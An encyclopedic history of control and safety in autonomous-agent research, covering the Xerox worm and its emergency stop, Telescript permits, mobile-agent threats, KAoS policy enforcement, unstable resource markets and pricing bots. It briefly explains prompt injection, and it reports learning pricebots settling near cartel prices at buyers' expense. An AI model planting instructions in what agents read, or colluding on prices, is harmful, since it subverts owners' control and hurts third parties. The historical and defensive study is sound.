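# Safety and control in research on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, from the 1980s to language-model agents

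## What agent researchers built and what they meant by control

In computer science, an autonomous agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions towards goals without step-by-step instruction. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact, whether or not they share goals. Research on both grew out of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1980s and became fashionable in the 1990s, when agent software sorted people's email, helped to run an electricity network in northern Spain and managed air traffic in trials at Sydney airport. The people who built these systems had to work out how to keep them predictable and stop them doing damage long before anyone connected a language model to tools.

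### What counts as an agent

Agent researchers never settled on one definition of an agent. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed them in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrassed everyone else in AI. Later authors kept returning to the definition in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the young field by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), which gives an agent four properties. Autonomy means that the agent operates without the direct intervention of people or other agents and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Social ability means that it can exchange messages with other agents and perhaps with people. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes. Pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, without waiting for a prompt.

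Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, pointed out that a thermostat and a small Unix program that displays an icon when mail arrives both sense and act on their own, but neither is flexible enough in how it meets its objective to qualify as an agent under these criteria. The medical expert system MYCIN doesn't qualify either, because it did not sense or act on an environment directly. A person typed in the findings and decided what to do with the advice. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and the word is most useful for describing the extent to which an agent decides for itself, without approval from a person or another agent.

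Jennings and colleagues listed four characteristics of a multi-agent system: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, the data are decentralized, the agents compute asynchronously (without waiting for a common clock), and there is no global control of the system. The absence of a central controller is therefore part of the definition rather than a fault to repair.

Many researchers went further and described agents in mental terms. The best-known scheme is the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, which derives from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In a BDI program, beliefs are its information about the environment, desires are the states of affairs it could try to bring about, and intentions are the ones it has chosen and committed resources to. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, works out its options, narrows them down to intentions and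 acts. OASIS, the system on trial at Sydney, worked this way and gave each arriving aircraft its own agent. An agent might believe that its aircraft is forty miles out and has two runways available, and choose to land on the first at 10:14. That landing is now an intention, so the agent does not reconsider it every second. If it receives news that the runway has closed, it updates its beliefs, drops the intention because the landing is no longer possible, and returns to its options.

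This scheme does not require the program to feel or want anything. Wooldridge and Jennings cite an example from another agent researcher, Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is coherently described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. People don't describe switches this way because they already understand how switches work. Mental vocabulary becomes useful when a mechanical explanation is too long to be practical, and Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description needs that vocabulary. By this definition, software becomes an agent at about the point where people can no longer follow its workings in detail. This complicates control, though Wooldridge and Jennings do not dwell on it.

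### From a workshop in 1980 to a joint conference in 2002

Until the 1980s most AI researchers studied planning, vision, learning and reasoning separately, and assumed that assembling them into a whole agent would be easy. Multi-agent research can be dated to 1980, when a group met at MIT for the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence. They decided to study how intelligent problem solvers could coordinate, and left the problem of splitting a computation across machines to others. In the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Task, an early test problem, agents scattered over an area each listened for vehicles in their own patch and traded tentative maps with their neighbours. In the Contract Net Protocol, from the same period, an agent with a task announces it, other agents bid, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. This balances the load, because busy agents need not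 bid, but the protocol cannot detect conflicts or interrupt a running task when something more urgent turns up.

The agents in most of these early systems had common goals. Following a 1985 paper by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth, Wooldridge and Jennings use "benevolence" for the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that each always tries to do what others ask of it. If agents are benevolent, controlling them is only a matter of coordination. In one air-traffic study, aircraft on conflicting courses chose one aircraft to plan for all of them. That arrangement makes less sense once agents represent different owners, and in the later 1980s researchers such as Katia Sycara and Rosenschein turned to negotiation between self-interested agents. Sycara's PERSUADER modelled a labour dispute, with one agent for the union, one for the company and one for a mediator.

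A separate line of work came from user interface design. Ordinary software acts only when the user clicks or types, and by the late 1980s some designers wanted programs that would cooperate with the user as a human assistant does. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective written partly by staff of the agent-software company of that name, dates the merging of these strands to the early 1990s. The internet then made the idea more widely known. Wooldridge and Jennings cite forecasts by the consultancy Ovum that the agent market would be worth US$3.5 billion in 2000 in one paper and US$2.6 billion in another. New conferences also appeared, and the review *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* lists three that first met in 1995, 1996 and 1997. In 2002 the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, the conference on Autonomous Agents and a workshop on agent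 theories and architectures merged to form AAMAS, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) still names among the field's reference events. Agent researchers also held a few workshops on safety between 2004 and 2006.

Much of the money came from public bodies that wanted agents for particular jobs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported early work on networks of sensors that track vehicles, and in the late 1990s it ran a programme called Control of Agent-Based Systems to make separately built military software work together. NASA wanted spacecraft that could find their own faults, and BDI software had already been shown to work for real-time fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. The European Commission's ESPRIT programme backed ARCHON, a platform for industrial multi-agent systems, which was used to manage electricity transport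 in northern Spain. Manufacturers wanted factories that could reorganise work when a machine broke down. Telephone companies found that new features such as call forwarding and caller identification kept interfering with one another in combinations that no designer had listed in advance. In one project, agents negotiated a solution to each conflict as the call was being set up.

Wooldridge and colleagues say that multi-agent systems never caught on as a programming paradigm comparable to object-oriented programming, although agents have returned since 2023, now built on large language models.

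### Why an agent cannot be called like a subroutine

In this literature, "control" usually refers to where the decision to act lies, which is narrower than keeping a machine in check. In an ordinary program, one piece of code calls another, and the called code runs. Object-oriented programming, the dominant style of the 1990s, lets each component (an object) guard its own data, but any other component can still invoke its public operations at any time, and the object cannot refuse to run them. Jennings and colleagues contrasted this with agents, which only make requests of one another, and summarized the difference as "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." If agent *j* asks agent *i* to perform an action, *i* may or may not do it, so the decision has moved from the caller to the receiver.

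Researchers gave up so much control for practical reasons. When different organisations build the agents in a system, nobody can assume that the agents share a goal, and an action that suits *j* may harm *i*'s owner. *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000) also argued that designers of a large, complex system cannot know in advance which components will need to interact, when or why, so the components should be able to decide for themselves while the system runs. Jennings gave the example of a factory making customised goods. The standard method is to schedule the whole plant each day, but the plant rarely keeps to the schedule because machines fail and jobs overrun. Several companies had instead given every part and every machine its own agent. A part's agent tries to get the part through all its operations, a machine's agent tries to keep the machine busy, and the schedule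 emerges from their bargaining. Jennings credited such systems with higher throughput and greater robustness to failure.

Jennings was equally clear about the drawback, which has the same source as the benefit. Each agent decides while running which of its goals need help, whom to ask and when, and those decisions depend on its internal state, its perception of its surroundings and its place in the organisation. The resulting pattern of interactions is therefore hard to predict. The outcome of each request is also uncertain, since the other agent may accept it, refuse it or bargain over it. There is also emergent behaviour, by which Jennings meant behaviour of the whole that cannot be explained from the behaviour of the individual parts. He judged predicting a whole system from its components to be extremely difficult and sometimes impossible.

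Jennings acknowledged that his paper contained no experiments and that no quantitative data showed agents to be better than other methods. His argument about requests hardly needs data, because it follows from the definition of an agent. How badly a whole system can diverge from its parts is an empirical question, and Jennings and colleagues report some evidence from Bazaar, a model of negotiation in which agents could learn from their dealings with one another. When every agent learned, their combined payoff was close to the best possible, and when none learned, it was very low. When only one agent learned, its own payoff rose, but the others' payoffs and the combined payoff fell. A designer testing that agent alone could not have seen the harm to the system.

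Jennings described three ways designers could limit the trouble: they could use interaction protocols that can be formally analysed, fix the organisation in advance, or restrict what agents may do to one another. He thought all three worked in particular applications but gave up some of the flexibility that had led people to choose agents. In the longer term, he hoped for a general theory of how groups of agents behave that would allow predictions without studying each agent's internals, but in 2000 he could offer only an outline of it.

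Two years before, Wooldridge and Jennings had raised similar worries in *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, as warnings to project managers. They sorted the mistakes they had seen into seven groups, from politics and management to implementation. Several concern control directly. One is having too many agents, which often means more than ten. They warned that the dynamics can then become too complex to manage, and that often the only way to learn what a system will do is to run it repeatedly. Part of the reason is the number of communication channels. Among *n* agents there are up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels if everyone can talk to everyone, but there can be as few as *n* − 1 if the designer restricts who talks to whom. For ten agents that is 45 against 9, and for fifty it is 1,225 against 49. They therefore advised using few channels and simple exchanges, ideally a request and a reply.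 They thought a coordinating agent in charge of the others would also help, but that this was often impossible and usually undesirable.

They also warned against the "anarchic" system, in which the developer puts a number of equal agents together and expects order to follow. They listed teams, hierarchies and go-betweens as remedies. Testing was another trap, because nearly every multi-agent system began as a prototype on one computer, where the developer had a single trace of events and a control panel. Once the agents ran on separate machines, the developer lost the control panel unless they gave up the advantages of distribution, and agents could deadlock (each waits for another and none can proceed). And because agent projects felt like research, developers forgot the routine parts of software development, including verification and testing.

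Wooldridge and Jennings admitted that their evidence looked anecdotal. It rested on a decade of building agent systems. Luck, a fellow agent researcher, called the result a reasoned and sensible assessment, which shows only that a colleague found the warnings credible. The worst outcome Wooldridge and Jennings name is a failed project. They do not mention injury, damage to property or harm to bystanders, even though they had worked on industrial control systems.

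### Four different concerns

Other agent researchers did worry about those larger harms, but they described them as several different problems, which are easy to confuse. The distinctions matter because a solution to one problem may not help with another.

An agent can achieve the goal it was given and still do harm, by spoiling something that the person cared about but did not mention. In a mild example from Wooldridge and colleagues, a travel agent program books a flight from London to Delhi with a nine-hour stop in Moscow because that saves £10. A human assistant would know not to do this. Nobody can in practice spell out every such preference in advance, and Wooldridge and colleagues count this difficulty among the main reasons the agents of the 1990s disappointed their users.

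People lose control of running agents when they cannot find, stop or correct them, even if the instructions were fine. The problem becomes acute when agents have what Wooldridge and Jennings called mobility, the ability to move around a network, because the owner of a machine may then be hosting a program that somebody else launched.

Coordination can fail even when every agent does its own job properly. Agents may wait for one another indefinitely, or crowd onto the same resource and then abandon it together. Jennings and colleagues listed chaotic and oscillating behaviour among the field's basic problems. Much of the work on coordination failure relies on norms, which are rules that state what agents must, may or must not do, and which agents may be able to break. Norms matter most when the agents are not a team. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems*, published by the American Academy of Arts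 and Sciences, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to avoid the drivers and pedestrians around it even though they do not share its destination.

Delegation means relying on another agent to do part of one's own plan, with or without an explicit agreement. Users can misplace that reliance by delegating the wrong task or by continuing to rely on an agent that has stopped being reliable. Wooldridge and Jennings saw the conditions for such mistakes in the way agent technology was being sold. In 1998 they wrote that people who did not know AI's record of failures often believed agents could reason and act like human beings. Their own 1995 survey had opened with imagined scenes of the near future, including one in which a digital assistant reads that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and starts looking into travel arrangements without being asked.

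## Programs that move between computers: the Xerox worm and mobile agents

People can lose control of a running program without anyone meaning harm. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described how this happened to them at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network. Many of the machines stood idle at night, running a memory test. To use this spare capacity, Shoch and Hupp wrote programs that spread across idle machines and gave them back afterwards. They borrowed the idea of a "tapeworm" program from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Such programs were later called mobile agents, a term that Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, thinks Jim White of the company General Magic probably coined around 1994.

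### How the worm spread, and how its authors stopped it

A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. Every segment kept a list of the others and regularly sent them its status. If one stopped sending updates for long enough, the rest treated it as failed and selected one machine to find a replacement. That machine checked the network addresses one by one until it found a free computer. Its segment then sent that computer a request to restart over the network and load a copy of the worm from the segment.

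The Alto's design prevented a worm from taking over a machine through the network, because the machine had to accept the request to restart. This also meant that nobody could restart a crashed Alto remotely. Shoch and Hupp omitted the code for writing to disks from the worm, since users might have left a disk in the drive.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon loaded its program onto that machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp speculated that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm therefore never reached its full size and kept taking over more machines. Nobody could tell which machines still held running segments of the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms.

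Shoch and Hupp had vaguely feared something like this and had built in an emergency stop. From a separate control program, they sent a special packet that ordered every worm to halt, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The stop worked because the running segments still responded to the packet. If the corruption had damaged the code that handled it, they would have had to go from room to room to stop the worm.

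Shoch and Hupp also saw worms grow for other reasons. Suppose a worm has two segments, at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the middle. Each segment treats the other as failed and starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection returns, the worm occupies four machines instead of two, although both segments followed their instructions correctly. Shoch and Hupp responded by making segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others would shut down, on the assumption that the fault was its own. The researchers also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network, kept a log and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past set limits.

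Shoch and Hupp report that after the test period the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. One worm was an alarm clock that telephoned its users, and another helped test network connections on as many as 120 machines. This is the developers' own account of one laboratory, where the machines were nearly alike and their users trusted the people writing the worms. The builders of mobile agents in the 1990s, by contrast, wanted to send programs to strangers' computers.

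### Telescript's permits

General Magic's Telescript was the first commercial system for mobile agents. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) illustrates its advantage with the example of deleting old files from a server. Normally, the user's computer requests a list of the files and then sends a separate request for each deletion, and the server answers every request. Deleting *n* files therefore takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 102 for fifty files. With Telescript, the user's computer sends a small program, the agent, which picks out and deletes the files on the server. Sending the agent takes one message, however many files there are. The user can also disconnect while the agent works, which mattered when home computers shared the family telephone line.

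White imagined electronic marketplaces in which an agent might buy theatre tickets and then order flowers for the same evening. Marketplace operators would be running other people's programs unattended, so Telescript had two main controls. The system verified which person or organisation an agent represented, and the agent could not hide or falsify this. Each agent also had a permit.

A permit specified which instructions an agent could use, such as the one for creating further agents, and the Telescript engine (the software that ran the agents) blocked any others. It could also cap the agent's lifetime, size and amount of computation, and the engine destroyed an agent that tried to exceed a cap. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that region of the network could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If the owner allowed 1,000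 units of computation and the place allowed 600, the agent could use 600.

An agent also had to share its allowance with any agents it created. *Info on Telescript*, a 1994 mailing-list note, describes permits as crucial for preventing agents from cloning themselves until the system crashed. In one of its examples, a place charges an agent 30 "Teleclicks" for access to a resource, so the allowance also limited spending.

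White gives the code for a shopping agent that travels to a warehouse and waits for a price to fall. The warehouse cuts its prices by 5 per cent on the first of each month. Suppose a lamp costs $100, the client will pay at most $91, and the agent sets out on 15 March with a lifetime of forty days. The price falls to $95 on 1 April and will reach $90.25 on 1 May, but the agent's lifetime ends on 24 April. If the agent just waited, the engine would destroy it that day and the client would hear nothing. White's agent avoids this by imposing a temporary permit on itself, set at 90 per cent of the real one. When the temporary permit runs out on 20 April, the engine notifies the agent instead of destroying it. The agent then gives up on the lamp and has four days left to return home and report.

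Permits addressed the kind of runaway growth that Shoch and Hupp had encountered. They couldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong tickets within its budget, and they worked only if every engine applied them correctly.

### Hostile agents and hostile hosts

Hosts and the agents that visit them need protection from each other. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorted the threats by who attacks whom.

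| Source of the threat | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | The host | The agent uses so much computing capacity that the host cannot serve others |
| An agent | Another agent on the same host | The agent poses as a well-known vendor to obtain credit card numbers |
| A host | An agent running on it | The host reads the agent's negotiating strategy or alters its data |
| An outside party | The agent system | Someone copies an agent's purchase order in transit and sends it again |

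They pointed out that an agent can also overload a host through a programming error, as the worm did.

Hosts could adapt existing computer security defences. They could isolate each agent in its own area of memory, refuse dangerous commands and check a digital signature to learn who had signed the code and whether anyone had altered it since. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that many users had begun to mistake a signature for a sign that software was safe. In proof-carrying code, a more ambitious defence, the program's author supplies a mathematical proof that the program obeys the host's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. This was not yet practical in 1999, partly because the proofs could become very large and authors needed automated help to produce them.

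Protecting an agent from its host is harder because the host executes all the agent's instructions. The host can read any unencrypted data the agent carries, change the agent's results or stop running it. Suppose an agent collects fares from three airlines' computers in turn. The third airline can read the first two offers and undercut them, or delete them. The owner's signature doesn't protect these offers, because it covers only what the agent carried when the owner sent it out.

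The agent cannot prevent such tampering, but its owner may be able to detect it. In one method, each host signs its offer together with a link to all the earlier offers and the name of the next host. If a later host removes or alters an offer, the owner can see that the links no longer match when the agent returns, although a host can still refuse to let the agent leave.

Jansen and Karygiannis judged that the risks were easier to reduce when an agent moved once than when it visited several hosts. Simple precautions restricted where the agent could go. An owner could limit it to hosts known to be trustworthy, or keep it on its home machine for sensitive transactions. A commercial system called Jumping Beans made agents return to a secure central machine between visits. In 2001, a workshop on the security of mobile multi-agent systems met alongside the Autonomous Agents conference in Montreal.

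### Control from outside the agent: KAoS and NOMADS

Telescript's limits applied only to agents written in the Telescript language. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, first at Boeing and later at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, wanted to govern agents built by other people in other ways. Their KAoS policy services keep the rules outside the agent, where an administrator can change them while the system is running. An authorisation permits or forbids an action, such as sending messages to another organisation's agents, in stated circumstances. An obligation requires an action when a certain event occurs, or waives that requirement. For example, it can require a log entry after each transaction. Software on the host intercepts what the agent tries to do and checks it against the policies. The agent does not have to understand the policies, so the checks also cover faulty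 or malicious agents.

NOMADS, a mobile-agent system from the same institute, added limits on resources. Jansen and Karygiannis had noted that Java, the usual language for mobile agents by then, could not track how much memory, processor time and network capacity each part of a program used. The NOMADS developers therefore wrote their own software for running Java programs. It could cap an agent's use of the processor, disk and network, and change the caps during a run. For DARPA's Control of Agent-Based Systems programme, Bradshaw's group combined the two systems in a demonstration set in an imaginary military coalition. When a hostile agent tried to overwhelm the machine it was running on, the system cut the agent's resources.

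This kind of external control is better at enforcing prohibitions than obligations. A host can block a message without any information about why the agent is sending it. It can carry out an obligation for the agent only if the action is mechanical, such as writing to a log, and it cannot fix a bad plan. These controls also do not protect an agent from a malicious host.

In the early 2000s Bradshaw's group used KAoS in work with NASA on teams of people and agents in space. One test case was the Personal Satellite Assistant, a small spherical robot that NASA was developing to float around a spacecraft and help the crew. Besides security, policies could now cover how agents interacted with people, for instance by requiring the robot to alert an astronaut to a problem or get approval before acting. This brought KAoS close to research on adjustable autonomy, in which the power to decide moves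 between agent and person.

### Why mobile agents faded

By 1999 companies had built several mobile-agent systems, but few organisations were using them. For *Mobile agent applications* (Milojicic, 1999), Dejan Milojicic asked five researchers and developers why. They disagreed about security. Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø said it was the main problem, and that the hardest part of it was the integrity of agents. David Kotz of Dartmouth College thought that researchers had largely solved security in theory for most purposes, though perhaps no single system was robust enough for many people to install.

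Kotz was more worried that the owners of computers had no reason to accept other people's agents. His group had invited organisations around the world to pool their machines for mobile agents, and only five had joined. Charles Petrie of Stanford, a critic of the technology, also thought people would accept the risk if they gained enough. He pointed out that they readily opened Microsoft Word attachments containing macros, small programs that could carry viruses.

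Three IBM researchers had already questioned the benefits of mobile agents in a 1994 report subtitled "Are They a Good Idea?", later reprinted as *Mobile Agents* (Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum, 1996). Petrie describes them as proponents, but says that in their experiment mobile agents showed promise only for real-time control and remote instruments. He also quotes a later message from Chess, who could think of almost no reason to want agents that visit several hosts, except that "it'd be a way cool thing to play with."

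Johansen's group also found that its real applications mostly needed agents to move only once, although it had begun by designing them to tour several hosts. In one application, an agent of 5 or 6 kilobytes travelled to a store holding terabytes of satellite images and filtered them there, which saved a great deal of network traffic. Single moves like this are also easier to secure than tours of several hosts.

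Five interviews cannot represent all the companies that turned mobile agents down, but Kotz and Danny Lange, who had led IBM's mobile-agent project Aglets, both conceded that conventional methods could do almost everything mobile agents could, and neither had anything to gain by saying so. Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, later argued that other ways of moving code offered similar advantages with far fewer problems. Security was therefore a real drawback, but probably not the decisive one, since the benefits were too small to persuade many people to accept it. Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, concluded from a discussion held in 2000 that the field should turn to mobile code in all its forms, including programs that a browser downloads and runs. Roth observed in 2004 that the only widespread mobile agents were malware.

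### Permissions for language-model agents

Most language-model agents stay on one system and call services elsewhere, the arrangement White wanted to replace. Their owners still have to decide what they may do and how much they may spend. The Substack essay *Back to the Future* contrasts Telescript's strict permits with today's agents, which it describes as having unchecked permissions and being open to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction.

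The Telescript engine enforced limits mechanically, as the essay says, but the system was less complete than the essay suggests. Caps on lifetime and computation can stop a runaway agent, but they do much less to stop an agent from sending one damaging email from an account it has permission to use.

Prompt injection is like the hostile host problem in that an outsider controls part of what determines the agent's behaviour. But a language-model agent usually runs on a system controlled by its owner or a supplier the owner chose, so separate software can check each action before it takes effect. The owner of a Telescript agent had no such check once the agent had moved to someone else's machine.

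Some recent proposals build on this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) suggests extending the login protocols that websites already use. An agent would have one credential that identifies it and another that records which user authorised it and for what. *Privilege Management of Mobile Agents* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 2000) had proposed something similar, a digitally signed "passport" listing a mobile agent's privileges. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for systems outside the agent that can trace its actions to a responsible person and help detect and reverse harmful ones. This is close to the approach of KAoS, with more attention to what happens after a failure.

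The old warning about signed code also applies to these credentials. Checking them can show a service whom an agent represents and what its user has allowed, but not whether a planted instruction has changed the agent's goal.

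## Agents in markets: unstable resource use and price wars

Permits and policies limit what a single agent may do, but they help little when many agents, each within its limits, make the same sensible choice at once and so make it worse for all of them. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg studied this problem at Xerox PARC, the laboratory that had produced the worm programs. In *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988), they compared a large computer network to an ecosystem, since its programs compete for resources that no central controller allocates.

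### How old information makes agents swing together

Huberman and Hogg set out the model in a lecture in Nadel and Stein's *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems* (1993). Each agent chooses between two resources, such as two computers. An agent's payoff from a resource depends on how many other agents are using it. Crowding lowers the payoff, but having some other users can raise it if the agents share partial results.

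Agents review their choices at random moments, at an average rate α, and pick the resource that looks better. Their estimates contain random errors of typical size σ and are out of date by a delay τ. If *f* is the fraction of agents using resource 1, then

d*f*/d*t* = α(ρ − *f*), with ρ = ½[1 + erf((*G*₁ − *G*₂)/2σ)].

Here *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two payoffs at a time τ earlier, and ρ is the probability that a reviewing agent prefers resource 1. The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so ρ is one half when the payoffs look equal and close to 1 when resource 1 looks much better.

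In the lecture's main example, *G*₁ = 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*², *G*₂ = 4 + 3*f* and σ = 0.25. The payoffs are equal when three-quarters of the agents use resource 1, which is also the split with the highest average payoff. With fresh information, the share of agents using resource 1 settles at about 0.70, slightly below three-quarters because of the agents' random errors.

Now suppose the information is ten time units old and agents review their choices about once per unit. All of them start on resource 2. The reports show both resources yielding 4, so reviewing agents choose at random, and about half the population has moved to resource 1 before any report of the move arrives. The next reports show resource 1 yielding 6.2 and resource 2 yielding 5.5. About 97 per cent of reviewing agents then choose resource 1, and they keep doing so until reports of the crowding arrive. By then resource 1 yields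 5.8 and resource 2 yields 6.9, so practically all the agents return to resource 2, where they started.

This sketch assumes each wave ends before the next reports arrive. In the full model the waves overlap, and Huberman and Hogg found that longer delays produced first regular oscillations and then chaos, in which the swings never settle into a pattern. Each agent reasoned soundly from its figures, which were roughly right until the agents' own moves made them wrong.

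In the same equation, with these payoffs, the steady state becomes unstable once information is older than about 0.57 of the average time between an agent's reviews. If agents review twice as often, half as much delay is enough to cause instability, so making each agent more responsive can destabilize the whole system. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that learn, and attributes the instability to their reactivity to delayed signals rather than to the learning. It also cites a 2012 result by Iijima in which delay does not cause instability, so the effect depends on the model.

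### Rewarding a mixture of strategies

*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) proposed a remedy that needs no central controller: give the agents different strategies and reward the successful ones. In the lecture's version, strategies differ in the age of the information they use. A strategy's share of the population moves towards its share of the total payoff. For instance, if a tenth of the agents follow a strategy and collect 12 per cent of the payoff, the strategy spreads.

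Hogg and Huberman tested this on the chaotic example above, with the basic delay of 10 and extra delays of 0 to 40. All agents began on resource 2. After a chaotic period, the system settled at exactly the point it would have reached without any delay. When the researchers disturbed it at time 1,500, it soon returned to that point.

Older information can help agents when usage oscillates. If usage rises and falls every 22 time units, a report that is 22 units old describes the present better than one that is 10 units old. The strategies that spread most had extra delays of 12, 26 and 34 units, which matched the main rhythms of the system. As they spread, agents stopped reacting to the same moment in the past, and the oscillations died away. Hogg and Huberman concluded that diversity was the real source of stability and that rewards were an efficient way to find a good mixture of strategies.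 When they allowed a narrower range of delays, the system kept oscillating.

The remedy was also less stable than the equations suggested. Youssefmir and Huberman (1995), in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, simulated 5,000 agents using 100 strategies with delays from 5 to 45. The system reached equilibrium, but sudden bursts of instability interrupted it. Many mixtures of strategies can keep the system stable, and agents looking for small improvements drift from one mixture to another, occasionally reaching one that doesn't keep it stable. In runs with 2,000 agents and three strategies, frequent switching brought more bursts but quicker recoveries.

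*Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) describes another drawback in a related model of learning agents. The settings that make oscillation less likely also make the agents more likely to settle on an inferior choice. The paper's other remedy is to have agents communicate often enough to keep the delay below the critical value.

Almost all of this evidence comes from equations and simulations, but Huberman's group built a working market called Spawn, in which programs bid against one another for time on networked computers. Even with only a few machines, a rough equilibrium price emerged, and the ratio between the prices of two kinds of machine closely matched the ratio of their speeds. A short, urgent task could outbid the others and briefly take over much of the network. People were reluctant to contribute their machines, partly because they feared crashes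 and partly because those with little computing to do had no use for the money their machines earned. Huberman and Hogg also expected problems with more sophisticated bidding programs, which could destabilise the market by trying to anticipate future demand.

### Price wars between pricing agents

By the late 1990s such bidders no longer seemed far off, and a group at IBM Research began studying how they would affect markets. In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart (1999) considered shopbots, which compare sellers' prices for a buyer, and pricebots, which adjust a seller's prices automatically. The online bookseller Books.com already used an early pricebot to check prices at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and set its own slightly below the lowest.

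If every seller does this, prices can cycle. In a simple case, two sellers each have a unit cost of 0.50, and buyers will pay at most 1.00. Half the buyers compare prices and buy from the cheaper seller, and the rest split evenly between the two. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival's price *p* gets three-quarters of the buyers and earns about 0.75(*p* − 0.50) per buyer in the market. A seller that instead charges 1.00 gets a quarter of the buyers and earns 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

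Each seller always chooses the price that earns it the most at that moment. If both charge 1.00, each earns 0.25. A cut to 0.99 raises one seller's profit to 0.3675, so one of them cuts, the other undercuts in reply, and the price falls step by step. At about 0.67, undercutting earns no more than the 0.125 a seller would earn at 1.00. One seller therefore returns to 1.00, its rival follows to 0.99, and the price war starts again.

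Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated a fuller version with five sellers and no production cost. A quarter of the buyers looked at one price, a quarter compared two and half compared all five. The maximum price buyers would pay was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sellers used one of three pricing methods.

| Pricing method | What the seller must know | Average profit if all five use it |
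|---|---|---|
| Draw a random price from a game-theoretic calculation | Buyers' habits and the number of sellers | 0.0129 |
| Choose the price that earns most right now | The same, and rivals' current prices | 0.0337 |
| Keep moving the price one way until profit falls, then reverse | Only its own profit | 0.0387 |
| For comparison: a cartel that always charges 0.50 | | 0.0500 |

The sellers with the least information earned the most, because they never saw the chance to undercut. But this would not last. When one of the five sellers switched to charging whatever price was most profitable at that moment, its profit rose from 0.0387 to 0.0690 and the others' fell to 0.0225. The others then had reason to switch too, and once all five had, each earned 0.0337, less than before anyone switched. Kephart and colleagues compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting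 but both lose if both defect.

*Price dynamics and quality in information markets* tested five pricing methods. All of them led to a stable price when buyers cared mainly about quality, but most led to large, repeated price wars when buyers cared mainly about price.

Kephart and colleagues also foresaw a race for speed, since the seller that changed its prices fastest earned most. If a dozen booksellers each requested a million comparisons from a shopbot every few minutes, the shopbot could receive over a billion requests a day and earn nothing from them. If sellers instead set a price only when someone asked, two of them could query each other in an endless loop. The group suggested that shopbots could charge for price information and that booksellers could bid for each customer in an auction. These solutions relied on economic incentives to control the agents, whereas other researchers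 would impose rules by design.

### When pricing agents learn

A seller might stop undercutting if it could foresee the retaliation. To give agents this foresight, the IBM group used Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much each action will earn over time. For every price its rival might charge, the agent estimates the profit from each price it could charge, giving less weight to later profits. It then chooses the price with the highest estimate.

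In a market with two sellers, each earned a profit of 0.0892 when both always chose the price that maximized their immediate profit. When one seller instead learned how to set its price, it followed the usual price war down to about 0.20 and then abruptly cut its price to 0.037. The rival stopped undercutting and returned to 0.50, so the learner skipped the least profitable part of the cycle. The learner's profit rose to 0.1089 and the rival's to 0.1076.

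Two sellers that were both learning were not guaranteed to settle on stable pricing policies. Sridharan and Tesauro explain in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions* that Q-learning reliably finds the best policy when its environment stays the same, but here each agent's learning keeps changing the other's environment. When the agents gave little weight to the future, they usually reached a stable, symmetrical pair of policies. When they gave it more weight, they came close to an asymmetrical pair but kept making small adjustments around it. Kephart and Tesauro (2000) called this pseudo-convergence in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*.

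In the unequal arrangement, one seller earned 0.1254 and the other 0.1171, and prices never fell below 0.44. Two sellers who always charged the monopoly price of 0.50 would have earned 0.125 each, so the learners together earned about 97 per cent of a cartel's profit, compared with 71 per cent for the two short-sighted sellers. Kephart and colleagues presented learning as a cure for price wars and called the result mutually beneficial. This benefited the sellers, but buyers paid nearly as much as they would have paid a monopolist.

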